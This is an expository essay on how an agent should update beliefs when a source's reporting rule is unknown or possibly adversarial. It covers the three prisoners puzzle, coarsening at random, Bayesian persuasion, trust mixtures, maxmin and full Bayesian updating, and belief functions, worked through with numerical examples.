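# Robust Belief Updating When Sources May Be Adversarial

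## Reports, sources and sets of probabilities

Robust belief updating is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it does not fully know how its information reached it. In the usual Bayesian account of learning, the agent starts with a probability for each possibility (its prior), learns that some event B has happened, and replaces its probability for any other event A with the conditional probability P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Statisticians and philosophers call this conditioning, or updating. Conditioning causes little trouble when the agent observes the world directly. It is harder when the agent relies on someone else's report, and harder still if that source wants the agent to adopt a particular belief.

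Statisticians encountered the problem in data with missing entries, economists in bets on urns of unknown composition, and philosophers in puzzles about prisoners and game shows. Much of this literature never mentions an adversary, but it provides the tools available for dealing with one.

### Why a report differs from the fact it states

In a family picked at random from all two-child families, with boys and girls equally common, the chance of two boys is 1/4 and the chance of at least one boy is 3/4. Suppose someone who knows the family truthfully says that there is at least one boy. Conditioning on that fact gives a probability of (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 for two boys, and some textbooks take the analysis no further.

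Hutchison (1999), in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, argued that 1/3 is usually the wrong answer to the two-child problem, which asks how probable it is that a family with two children has two boys, given that it has at least one. If the informant picks one of the children at random and names its sex, half of the families in which a boy is named have two boys, so the answer is 1/2. If the informant instead mentions a girl whenever there is one, "there is a boy" means that there are no girls, and the probability of two boys is 1. The same informant's "there is a girl" makes the probability of two girls 1/3, the textbook figure. The informant tells the truth in every case, but the answer depends on the reporting rule, which is the source's procedure for choosing a report in each state of the world. Hutchison's remedy is to condition on the observer's having found out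 that there is a boy, rather than on there being one.

Let U be the set of states in which the report's claim is true. *Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, uses a result from the statistics of missing data to determine when the difference can be ignored. Conditioning on U gives the right answer if and only if the source would issue that report with the same probability in every state in U that the agent thinks possible. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". The girl-first informant fails it, since he says "boy" with probability 1 about a family of two boys and with probability 0 about a mixed one. Grünwald and Halpern's main finding is that the condition holds rather rarely.

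So the agent needs to know the reporting rule, and it may not. The statistician Glenn Shafer made this point with the three prisoners puzzle in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992). One of Art, Bob and Carl will die, each with equal probability, and the other two will go free. The guard knows who will die. He may not tell Art his own fate, but he agrees to name one other prisoner who will go free, and he names Carl. If Art conditions on "Carl will go free", his chance of dying rises from 1/3 to 1/2. This can't be right, because it would also have risen to 1/2 if the guard had named Bob, so Art would have made his prospects worse merely by asking.

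Art should condition on "the guard says Carl will go free". To do that, he needs to know how often the guard would name Carl rather than Bob if Art were the one to die. If the guard would toss a fair coin in that case, Art's chance of dying stays at 1/3. If the guard names Carl only when he must, Art is safe. If the guard always names Carl when he can, Art's chance of dying rises to 1/2. If Art has no evidence about the guard's habits, then, as Shafer put it, he has no way of making a good Bayesian argument. Shafer also warned that a policy of conditioning on whatever information comes along leaves the agent open to paradox, "and perhaps even to manipulation by those supplying the information."

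The standard Bayesian reply is to condition on everything one has learned, including the fact that one learned it. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, answered that this implicitly requires a probability model of the agent's entire learning process, and that once this requirement is explicit, it is obvious that the agent often cannot meet it.

### Ways to mislead

Lying is the most obvious way to mislead, but little of the literature relies on it. Grünwald and Halpern assume that every report is true, and all of their puzzles still arise. Allowing for lies does make one difference, because the agent can then no longer rule out the states that contradict a report. It can do so when it knows the report is true, even if the source chose the report to mislead.

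A source that never lies can still choose which truths to tell. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a small example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). A coin lands heads either 2/3 of the time or 1/3 of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? Yudkowsky's answer is that it could be almost anything, and the arithmetic bears him out:

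- The speaker decided before the first flip to report on those three and no others. Each head doubles the odds, so the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is 8/9.
- The speaker lists every head there was. Then the other seven flips were tails, the odds are 1 to 16, and the probability is 1/17.
- The speaker wants the listener to believe in heads, and names three heads at random whenever there are three to name. Even a tails-heavy coin gives him enough material about 70% of the time, so the announcement means little, and the probability is about 0.59.

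Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, describe a less artificial case in which an investigator with pharmaceutical funding truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. They call this paltering.

A source's omissions are also evidence if the agent knows what the source could have said. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky describes listening to a clever arguer who has been hired to argue that a certain box holds a diamond and may use only true statements. The listener's probability for the diamond starts at one half and rises with each point, then falls sharply when the arguer says "Therefore...", because the listener learns that no more points are coming. An agent can draw this inference only if it has some idea of how much the arguer would have had to say if the diamond were there, so an unexplained silence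 from an unfamiliar source may be very weak evidence.

Multiple sources pose a further danger because they may coordinate. In court, prosecution and defence each have a motive to reveal what the other would rather hide, so in theory the court hears everything. That protection disappears if the two sides have made a deal. Coordination can also make agreement between witnesses less informative. If two sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong together 1% of the time. If the agent does not know how the errors are related, it can say only that the probability of a joint error is between 0 and 10%, by the bounds for unknown correlations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). At 10%, whenever one source is wrong the other is too, so the second report adds nothing to the first.

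### Sets of priors and the maxmin rule

In all of these examples, the agent could work out the right answer if it knew the reporting rule. A strict Bayesian who doesn't know the rule will put a probability on each candidate rule. Others think such probabilities would be made up, and prefer to keep every distribution the evidence allows in an unweighted set, called the set of priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this set to a committee in which each member has a complete set of precise opinions and the whole committee represents the agent's state of belief.

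The usual illustration comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles; 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Red has probability 1/3 under every prior in the set, while the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3.

The smallest probability that the set gives an event is its lower probability, and the largest is its upper probability. For blue these are 0 and 2/3. The upper probability of an event is always 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite, so "not blue" has a lower probability of 1/3. Both can also be read as prices. A cautious agent will pay no more than the lower probability for a ticket that pays 1 if the marble is blue, and will not sell one for less than the upper probability. A forum post, *Imprecise Probability I*, uses this reading, and its subtitle proposes that the gap between the two prices measures "adversariality".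 That seems too strong, because a wide gap may come from fear of an opponent but may just as well come from not knowing what is in the urn.

When different priors lead to different rankings of the options, the agent needs a rule for choosing. The maxmin rule is to choose the act whose lowest expected utility over the set of priors is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, introduce it with two urns of 100 balls. Urn A has 50 black and 50 red balls, while the agent knows only that each ball in urn B is black or red. A winning bet pays $100. If the agent considers every composition of urn B possible and values money in proportion to its amount, a bet on either colour has a worst-case expected value of $50 with urn A and $0 with urn B. Many people prefer urn A whichever colour they bet on. No single probability for urn B can explain this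 preference, because black and red cannot both have a probability below one half.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent ranks its options in this way exactly when its preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. Most of the axioms are standard, and the unusual part concerns hedging. If an agent facing urn B tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back, it wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains. This mixture is worth $50, although each bet alone is worth nothing. Under ordinary expected utility theory, mixing two equally good bets can never produce a better one. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow it, and require only that the agent's ranking of two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same sure payoff. Their theorem covers choices made at one moment, with the set of priors held fixed, so it does not settle what should happen to the set when a report comes in.

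According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a rival explanation of the urn choices. They think people treat the odds as something the other side can rig, because in ordinary life somebody who offers a bet probably has an advantage. An agent with a single precise prior who models this suspicion as a game can also prefer urn A. So a preference for known odds is not, by itself, evidence that the agent has a set of priors.

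### Belief functions

Some sets of priors can be described more simply by belief functions. Ordinary probability spreads one unit of mass over single states, while a belief function comes from spreading it over sets of states. Some of the mass can then support the claim that the true state is in a given set without indicating which member it is.

*Respecting evidence* (Smith, 2022) gives the example of a detective with six suspects: Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave, Edwina and Frank. A witness says that a woman left the building. If the detective trusts the witness to degree 0.7, say, then 0.7 of the mass goes on the set {Alice, Carol, Edwina} and 0.3 goes on the set of all six. The 0.3 goes on the full set rather than on the men because an unreliable witness gives no information, rather than reliably false information.

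The degree of belief in an event is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside it:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A,

where m(B) is the mass on B, the empty set has none, and the masses add up to 1. The detective believes that a woman did it to degree 0.7 and that a man did it to degree 0. The matching upper figure adds up the mass on every set that overlaps the event, which gives 1 for a woman and 0.3 for a man.

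Dividing each set's mass among its members in every possible way produces a set of priors whose lower probability is the original belief function. Not every set of priors has a belief function as its lower probability; Gong and Meng (2017) note in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that belief functions are a small and special class. Smith accepts the translation into priors but thinks it misses the point that evidence can support a set of possibilities directly without supporting any of its members. The disagreement looks verbal until new evidence arrives, when it matters whether the agent should update the priors or the masses.

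Belief functions are best suited to modeling unreliable testimony, and Shafer counts the partially reliable witness among their canonical examples. In the general pattern that *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) describes, the agent has probabilities for an auxiliary question, here whether the witness is reliable, and each answer to it is compatible with a set of answers to the question the agent cares about.

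### The captured source

We can compare the rules using one numerical example. An agent wants to know whether a hypothesis H is true and assigns it a prior probability of 1/2. A source will report either "H" or "not-H". An honest source is right 90% of the time, whether H is true or false. An adversary controls the source with probability 0.2, independently of whether H is true. The adversary knows whether H is true and chooses the report.

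A state combines whether H is true with what the source reports, so there are four states. The agent divides the 0.8 probability that the source is honest among the individual states. For the 0.2 probability that the source is captured, the agent knows only how much goes to H and how much to not-H. It has no probabilities for the adversary's choice of report, so it assigns H's share to the two states where H is true without dividing it between them, and does the same for not-H.

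| Where the mass sits | Mass | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| H, source says H | 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 |
| H, source says not-H | 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 |
| not-H, source says H | 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 |
| not-H, source says not-H | 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 |
| H, either report | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.2 |
| not-H, either report | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.2 |

The same example written as a set of priors needs two unknown numbers. Let *a* be the probability that a captured source says H when H is true, and *b* the probability that it says H when H is false. Then

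P(H, says H) = 0.36 + 0.1*a* and P(not-H, says H) = 0.04 + 0.1*b*,

and the set contains one prior for every choice of *a* and *b* between 0 and 1. An adversary who always lies has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. One who pushes H regardless of the truth has *a* = *b* = 1. An adversary could also copy the honest source exactly, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, perhaps to build up trust for later. The masses carry no information about what the adversary wants.

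Before the source speaks, every prior in the set gives H a probability of 1/2. The priors differ only on the probability that the source will say H, which ranges from 0.40 to 0.60, so all of the agent's ignorance is about the source. The example is deliberately simple. The source cannot stay silent, there is no second source for it to coordinate with, and a captured source can only tell the truth or lie.

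Now the source says H. Different rules for updating a model like this one give different results. Whichever rule the agent uses, it has to decide what probability, or range of probabilities, to give H now, and at what price it would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if H is true.

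## The view that one should model the source and condition as usual

For a Bayesian, the captured source needs no new rule. The agent should describe the possible states so that each one includes what the source reports, assign a probability to every state, and condition on the report it received. On this view, conditioning goes wrong only when the agent's list of states leaves out how the source chose its report. Even people who propose alternatives accept this. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) develops a cautious substitute for conditioning, but attributes the errors to "conditioning within the wrong sample space" and not to conditioning itself.

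### The three prisoners with the guard's habit as a number

Grünwald and Halpern use a version of the three prisoners puzzle in which two prisoners will die and one will live, the reverse of Shafer's version. The prisoners, A, B and C, are equally likely to live. A asks the guard to name another prisoner who will die. If B is to live, the guard must name C, and if C is to live, he must name B. He has a choice only if A is to live, in which case he names B with probability *d*.

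| Who lives | Whom the guard names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | *d*/3 |
| A | C | (1 − *d*)/3 |
| B | C | 1/3 |
| C | B | 1/3 |

Suppose the guard names B. Two rows of the table remain, with probabilities *d*/3 and 1/3, so

P(A lives | guard names B) = (*d*/3) / (*d*/3 + 1/3) = *d*/(1 + *d*).

As *d* goes from 0 to 1, A's chance of living rises from 0 to 1/2. It stays at 1/3 only if the guard tosses a fair coin (*d* = 1/2). Conditioning only on the fact that B will die gives 1/2, which is right only when *d* = 1.

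If the guard names C instead, A's chance of living is (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). For every value of *d*, A's chances average 1/3 when weighted by how often the guard gives each answer. So no habit of the guard's can raise A's confidence of living on average, as long as A knows the habit.

The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat. The contestant's door corresponds to prisoner A. It hides the car with probability *d*/(1 + *d*), and the other closed door hides it with probability 1/(1 + *d*), which is at least 1/2. The contestant therefore loses nothing by switching, whatever the host's habit. So an agent can sometimes choose well without knowing the reporting rule, but not always. For example, a ticket that costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the car is behind the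 original door is worth buying only if *d* is more than 2/3.

### When the agent can ignore the reporting rule

Grünwald and Halpern call the short list of states (A lives, B lives, C lives) the naive space. They call the four rows of the table, which combine who lives with what the guard says, the sophisticated space. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the correct answer if its probabilities are correct. Conditioning in the naive space is a shortcut that gives the same answer only under coarsening at random, which means that the source is equally likely to issue a given report in every state where that report is true.

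The guard cannot meet this condition. "B will die" is true if either A or C is to live. He says it with probability *d* if A is to live and with probability 1 if C is, so the condition requires *d* = 1. But then he never says "C will die" if A is to live and always says it if B is, so the condition fails for that report.

The same problem arises whenever a source has two possible reports and there are states where both are true, states where only the first is, and states where only the second is. A truthful source must give the first report where only that one is true, so coarsening at random requires it to give the first report with certainty where both are true. The same argument applies to the second report, and the source cannot be certain to give both. With three overlapping reports, the condition can hold, but only in special patterns, such as when exactly two of the three are true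 in every state. If all three pairs can occur, the source must choose between the two true reports with probability exactly 1/2. Any preference for one of them breaks the condition, and Gill and Grünwald (2008) note in *An Algorithmic and a geometric characterization of coarsening at random* that a small change in the parameters can be enough to destroy it. The condition is guaranteed only when the possible reports never overlap.

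Statisticians nevertheless rely on coarsening at random a good deal, often with good reason. Suppose that a researcher picks one of several sensors without looking at the world, and the chosen sensor reports whatever it detects. Coarsening at random holds here even if different sensors give overlapping reports, because the choice of sensor does not depend on the facts. The same is true of the speaker who decided which three coin flips to announce before anyone had flipped the coin. The assumption usually fails when a source looks at the facts before deciding what to mention, as an adversary has strong reason to do.

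An agent cannot detect the selection from the reports alone, however many it collects. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins, which implies that any long-run frequencies of reports are compatible with coarsening at random. For example, if the guard names B and C half the time each, the condition could hold, but only if A always lives or never does. The agent would need other information to rule out the condition, such as that A lives a third of the time.

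### Sources with something to gain

So the Bayesian has to think about what the source wants. In the captured source example, this takes two numbers. The agent is unsure about *a* and *b*, the probabilities that an adversary says "H" when H is true and when it is false. For a single report, only the agent's average estimates of *a* and *b* matter, because the probability of each state rises in proportion to them:

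P(H | source says H) = (0.36 + 0.1*a*) / (0.40 + 0.1*a* + 0.1*b*).

| What the agent expects an adversary to do | Probability of H after "H" | Probability of H after "not-H" |
|---|---|---|
| Always lie | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Say "H" whatever the truth | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Copy the honest source | 0.90 | 0.10 |

An agent who expects the adversary to push H discounts a report of "H" but gives "not-H" the full weight of an honest report, since only an honest source would have sent it. Most people treat an admission against interest the same way. The agent needs no special rule for this, because it follows from conditioning once the agent has a view about the source's motives.

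Silence can be treated similarly. Milgrom (1981) argued in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10, with each value equally likely. The seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but cannot fake a proof, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If they paid the overall average of 5.5 for a silent seller's product, every seller with a quality of 6 or more would prove it. The remaining silent sellers would average 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would prove it too. The argument repeats until buyers take silence to mean a quality of 1. Reasoning about the seller's motives thus lets buyers learn the quality even when the seller would prefer to hide it.

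Buyers also have to know that the seller could have proved the quality. Suppose half of all sellers have no proof. In the same example, sellers who have proof now stay silent if their quality is 4 or less, and buyers pay about 4.6 for an unproved product. A seller who can prove that his product is a 1 therefore gets about 4.6 by staying silent, because buyers can't distinguish him from sellers without proof. Buyers still pay the right price on average, but only because they know that half of sellers have no proof. If they wrongly assumed that all sellers had proof, they would offer 1 for unproved products that were worth about 5.1 on average.

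*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the source more power by letting it design the evidence. A prosecutor wants a conviction, and a judge wants the correct verdict. Both think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run (which witnesses, which forensic tests) and has to report the result honestly. The judge knows which investigation he chose. She always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation reveals the truth.

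The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the judge's probability of guilt is 1/2. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when indifferent, so she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

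By her own standard, the judge is no worse off. If she acquits everybody, she is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, she is right about all 40 people she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is again 70. An agent who knows the reporting rule could always ignore the report, so responding optimally cannot lower its expected utility. The constraint that protected prisoner A also applies here, because the source can choose how the judge's beliefs spread around their average but cannot move the average. Her probability of guilt is 0 in 40% of cases and 1/2 in 60%, which averages to 0.3, her starting point.

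This is probably the Bayesian side's best result against manipulation. It shows that a source can steer an agent a great deal without harming it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the source gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game between the same two parties, including games in which the source can lie, so this gain limits what a manipulator can achieve against a Bayesian who understands the game. Third parties can still be harmed, since 30 innocent defendants go to prison who would otherwise have gone free.

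The judge's protection depends on her knowing the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption for some real cases, such as clinical trials, where researchers must register the design before they enrol anyone. Suppose the judge wrongly thinks the investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and only 10% of innocent ones. After a "guilty" result, she would put the probability of guilt at 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81. A prosecutor free to make up results could announce "guilty" every time, and she would convict everybody and be right in 30 cases out of 100. If she ignored him and acquitted everybody, she would be right in 70. A source may also keep its rule vague on purpose, a case that Kamenica and Gentzkow's model excludes.

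### Updating with incomplete trust

Agents often know a source's stated reporting rule but are unsure whether it is the real one. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, the economists Noor and Yang (2026) study how a rational agent would update in that case. They start from axioms that together amount to ordinary Bayesian updating on the stated rule, and treat one of them, Homogeneity, as the mark of complete trust. Homogeneity requires the agent's belief after a report to stay the same if the report becomes rarer by the same factor in every state. Under Bayes' rule only the ratios between states matter, so a report with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 in two states has the same effect as one with probabilities 0.0002 and 0.0001.

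Noor and Yang think that a sensible agent will often violate this. Their example is a text message asking for money. Suppose a relative sends such a message with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 when not, and an acquaintance with probability 0.0002 when in need and 0.0001 when not. A scammer posing as either of them always asks for money. Suppose also that the agent starts out 50% sure that the person is in need and 99% sure that the message is genuine (both figures are illustrative). The relative's message raises the probability of need to 0.66, close to the 0.67 that complete trust would give. The acquaintance's message raises it only to 0.502, because a request that is so unlikely from the real person almost certainly came from a scammer.

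Noor and Yang then dropped Homogeneity and kept the other axioms. With one mild addition, that there is some source the agent treats as uninformative, they proved that the agent must act as if it were applying Bayes' rule to a mixture of two reporting rules:

*τ* × (stated rule) + (1 − *τ*) × (suspected rule),

where *τ* is the agent's trust in the stated rule, and its behaviour determines *τ* uniquely. The captured source fits the formula, with *τ* = 0.8, the honest source as the stated rule and the adversary's habits as the suspected one. Noor and Yang themselves use an adversary who pushes one answer regardless of the truth as an example. Their theorem supports the Bayesian view in a fairly strong way. An agent who doubts its source but accepts the remaining axioms has no reason to abandon Bayes' rule, and needs only a larger model.

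The mixture can also produce something that looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. Suppose an agent with a prior of 0.8 for H hears from an honest source that is right 90% of the time, but suspects with probability 0.2 that the source is tossing a coin. The agent thinks an honest source would probably report "H", so hearing "H" raises its trust from 0.80 to 0.86. A report of "not-H" seems more like the coin and lowers its trust to 0.68, so the agent discounts reports that contradict it. If the source is in fact honest, the agent's probability for H after one report averages about 0.82, up from 0.8. An agent who started at 0.2 would average about 0.18. Two people who disagree can thus listen to the same honest source and move further apart on average, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

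Noor and Yang show that this pattern arises only if the stated source is more accurate than the suspected one in both states. If the agent with a prior of 1/2 instead suspects an adversary who always says "H", and the source is honest, its probability for H averages 0.43 after one report, so the agent drifts towards "not-H" whatever it believed before. If the suspected source is more accurate than the stated one, extreme opinions move towards the middle. The level of trust affects only the size of these effects.

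The model doesn't explain everything psychologists call confirmation bias. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, people on both sides of the death penalty debate read the same mixed evidence and became more confident in their own position. Noor and Yang can reproduce this result only by adding the plausible assumption that people with different priors also suspect different things about the source.

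On this view, an adversary can keep an agent believing H when H is false by lowering its trust in honest sources, without sending it any false evidence about H. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, with a prior of 0.8 for H, hears "not-H" from the honest source. Its probability for H falls to 0.31 if it trusts the source completely, to 0.47 if its trust is 0.8, and only to 0.74 if its trust is 0.2.

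### Where the prior over the adversary comes from

All of this requires the agent to have probabilities for what an adversary would do, and critics say that it usually has no good way of getting them. In the captured source example, a wrong guess about *a* and *b* does limited damage because the agent knows that the source is honest with probability 0.8, but the agent can still lose money. For example, an agent that treats an adversary as a coin-tosser arrives at 0.82 after hearing "H", and so might pay 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if H is true. If adversaries in fact always lie, the ticket is worth only 0.72, and the agent loses 0.08 on average compared with ignoring the report and buying nothing.

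But the 0.2 is also a guess. If the true probability of capture is 0.6 and adversaries always lie, the probability of H after a report of "H" is 0.36. The report is evidence against H, so the agent updated in the wrong direction by moving from 0.50 to 0.82.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct such errors, even if the same source reports repeatedly and the agent later finds out which reports were true. An adversary who lies at once will expose himself, but he can instead copy the honest source until a report matters, and his track record up to then will be exactly what an honest source would produce. The agent's probability that the source is such an adversary stays at 0.2 after a thousand reports. What the agent should believe when the important report arrives depends on when it expects the adversary to start lying, and the thousand reports contain no information about that. Noor and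 Yang acknowledge a related limit. Their formula keeps the suspected rule and the level of trust fixed while the stated rule varies, but a strategic source may change its behaviour to suit the rule it has announced, and the announcement may itself be evidence about whether to trust the source.

Sometimes the agent can't even write down the states. Grünwald and Halpern discuss Judy Benjamin, a soldier lost in a region divided into Red and Blue territory. Headquarters radios that it isn't sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular half of it. To condition in the sophisticated space, she would need a prior over everything headquarters might have said. She surely had no such list in mind before the call, and she may realize she needed one only after hearing the message.

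A Bayesian can reply that the agent should construct the list now and ask what she would have thought. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, criticizes this kind of repair. He grants that one can nearly always find some description of the evidence, and some prior, that make conditioning produce the right answer. But he argues that if people find the description by working backwards from the answer, the rule has not helped them reach it. This seems right as a complaint about guidance, but it doesn't show that conditioning on a good model of the source, when the agent has one, ever gives the wrong result.

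The best Bayesian reply is that the alternatives also rest on assumptions. An agent who keeps a whole set of priors for the captured source still assumes that capture has probability 0.2, that it is independent of H, and that the honest source is right 90% of the time. An agent who plans for the worst possible source has also made an assumption about it. van Ommen and colleagues admit that such sources are rare, since a newspaper that slants its stories probably wants to sell copies, not to make its readers as ignorant as possible. They also point out that their worst-case answers can be read as recommending a particular prior over the source's behaviour. In the Monty Hall problem, the answer matches a host who tosses a fair coin, which many Bayesians would have assumed anyway. A Bayesian who knows something about the source's motives can also use that knowledge, for instance to believe an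 admission against interest, whereas an agent prepared for every conceivable adversary may have to discard that knowledge.

The reply succeeds against anyone who claims to assume nothing. It is less convincing as a defence of any particular number, because some assumptions are much easier to justify than others. An agent with no evidence about its adversary's habits can safely say that *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 1, but it would struggle to explain why they should average one half.

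## The view that every prior should be updated

An agent that knows only that *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1 can keep every pair of values instead of averaging them, apply Bayes' rule to each resulting prior separately, and carry forward the whole set of posteriors. Economists call this full Bayesian updating, and statisticians call it the generalized Bayes rule. The new lower probability of an event is the smallest conditional probability that any prior in the set gives it, and the new upper probability is the largest.

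In the captured source example, the probability of H after a report of "H" ranges from 0.36/0.50 = 0.72, on the prior where a captured source always lies (*a* = 0, *b* = 1), to 0.46/0.50 = 0.92, on the prior where a captured source always tells the truth (*a* = 1, *b* = 0). After a report of "not-H", it ranges from 0.08 to 0.28.

An agent that follows the maxmin rule will therefore pay at most 0.72 for a ticket that pays 1 if H is true. The Bayesian who expected adversaries to toss a coin was willing to pay 0.80, and lost 0.08 on average if they lied instead. The maxmin agent cannot lose on average by buying, however adversaries behave, if the other numbers in the example are right. But if adversaries in fact copy the honest source, the ticket is worth 0.90, and the agent still turns it down at 0.80.

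With two unknown numbers, one can find the extremes by hand. For belief functions, Fagin and Halpern (1990), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, proved a formula that gives the lower end directly:

Bel(A | B) = Bel(A and B) / [Bel(A and B) + Pl(not-A and B)].

Here Pl, the plausibility, is the total mass on every set that overlaps the event. In the example, Bel(H and says H) is 0.36, and Pl(not-H and says H) is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, because the adversary might put all of not-H's loose mass on "H". The result is again 0.36/0.50. The formula gives the lower end because *x*/(*x* + *y*) is smallest when *x* is as small and *y* as large as possible, and a single prior can achieve both. The upper end uses the largest *x* and the smallest *y*. Bel(B) must be above zero so that every prior gives the report a positive probability.

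Several researchers had found the formula independently. Fagin and Halpern spotted it, "lost in a welter of notation", in a 1967 paper by the statistician Arthur Dempster, whose rule for conditioning is different. They added a proof that the updated lower probability is itself a belief function, so the agent can describe its new opinion with masses too. But Jaffray showed in 1992 that these masses do not generally determine the whole set of updated priors, so an agent that expects more reports should keep the set.

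### Why keep every prior?

In *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Pires (2002) derived full Bayesian updating from an axiom about consistency between choices before and after an event. Suppose that, once the event has happened, the agent would be indifferent between some act and a sure payoff of *y*. According to the axiom, a package that delivers the act if the event happens and *y* if it doesn't should then be worth exactly *y* to the agent beforehand.

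With the captured source, the agent values the ticket at 0.72 after hearing "H". The package is then the ticket if the source says "H" and 0.72 in cash if it says "not-H". If adversaries always lie, each report has probability 1/2, and the package is worth 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.72. No other prior makes it worth less, so the axiom holds. The axiom would fail if the agent valued the ticket at any other amount after "H". For example, at 0.82 the package would contain 0.82 in cash but be worth only 0.77 beforehand, and at 0.60 it would contain 0.60 in cash but be worth 0.66.

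The general argument is nearly as short. Under a prior *p*, the package has an expected value of

*p*(E) × (value of the act given E) + (1 − *p*(E)) × *y*.

This is a weighted average of *y* and the value that *p* gives the act once E has happened. If every prior gives E a positive probability, the lowest of these averages equals *y* exactly when the lowest value of the act given E is *y*. Pires assumes that the agent uses the maxmin rule both before and after E, and that after E it ignores what it would have received if E had not happened. Under these assumptions, the axiom holds if and only if the agent updates every prior by Bayes' rule.

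The axiom is modest because it covers only packages whose off-event payoff matches the value of the act. With other off-event payoffs, the agent may no longer want to carry out its advance plan.

Pires also argues, more intuitively, that a maxmin agent is conservative and so would not discard a prior unless it was sure the prior was false. A report does not prove a prior false just because the prior gave it a low probability. Pires concedes that some will find this extreme, since the agent goes on using priors that gave the event a tiny probability. This objection is weak in the captured source example, because every prior gave "H" a probability between 0.40 and 0.60, so none made it very unlikely.

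Elsewhere it can matter a great deal. Gong and Meng show that an agent that starts with no information about a hypothesis can never learn about it by this rule, however strong the evidence. Suppose the set contains every prior probability for H strictly between 0 and 1, and the source is known to be honest and right 90% of the time. Ten independent reports of "H" multiply the odds on H by about 3.5 billion. But the set includes priors with odds far lower than one in 3.5 billion, so the updated probabilities still range from 0 to 1. The rule is useful only if the agent has already excluded extreme priors for some other reason. The captured source example does this by fixing the prior for H at 1/2.

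### Unknown reporting rules

The case for updating every prior is strongest when the agent is ignorant about the source. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, consider a disease that 1% of patients have and a test that detects it perfectly. One patient's result is missing. The probability that this patient is healthy is 0.99 only if positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing. The patient is certainly healthy if the laboratory loses only negative results, and certainly ill if it loses only positive ones.

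Their conservative rule makes no assumption about why the result is missing. The probability of disease given a missing result is a weighted average of the probabilities given a positive and a negative result. The weights depend on how often each kind of result goes missing, and since the rule assumes nothing about that, they could be anything. The agent therefore calculates the probability of disease for each possible result and keeps the whole range between them. For the perfect test, the range is 0% to 100%. For a poorer test, where a positive result would mean a 9% chance of disease and a negative result a 0.1% chance, it is 0.1% to 9%.

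This is a lot to lose over one missing item. The agent had a good base rate of 1%, and anyone who can hide the result of the perfect test can take it away. De Cooman and Zaffalon reply that the ignorance is real, and that the only remedy is to find out more about how results go missing. They apply the rule to expert systems that classify objects from a list of attributes, some of them missing, and their program may return several classes instead of one. Learning more about the missing attributes can shorten that list, but it can never bring back a class that the program has already ruled out.

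The captured source leaves a narrower range because the agent knows that the source is honest with probability 0.8. If the probability of capture is *c*, the probability of H after a report of "H" lies between 0.9(1 − *c*) and 0.9 + 0.1*c*, a range of width *c*. When capture is certain, the range is again 0 to 1.

*Updating Under Imprecise Information* (Lin and Payró, 2024) separates two ideas that full Bayesian updating combines. The agent receives a signal and has a list of the information structures (here called reporting rules) that might have produced it. Under an axiom called Total Information Agreement, the agent should choose an uncertain act over a sure payoff if the act would be better under every rule on the list. If the sure payoff would be at least as good under even one rule, the agent should take it, according to a second axiom, Default to Certainty.

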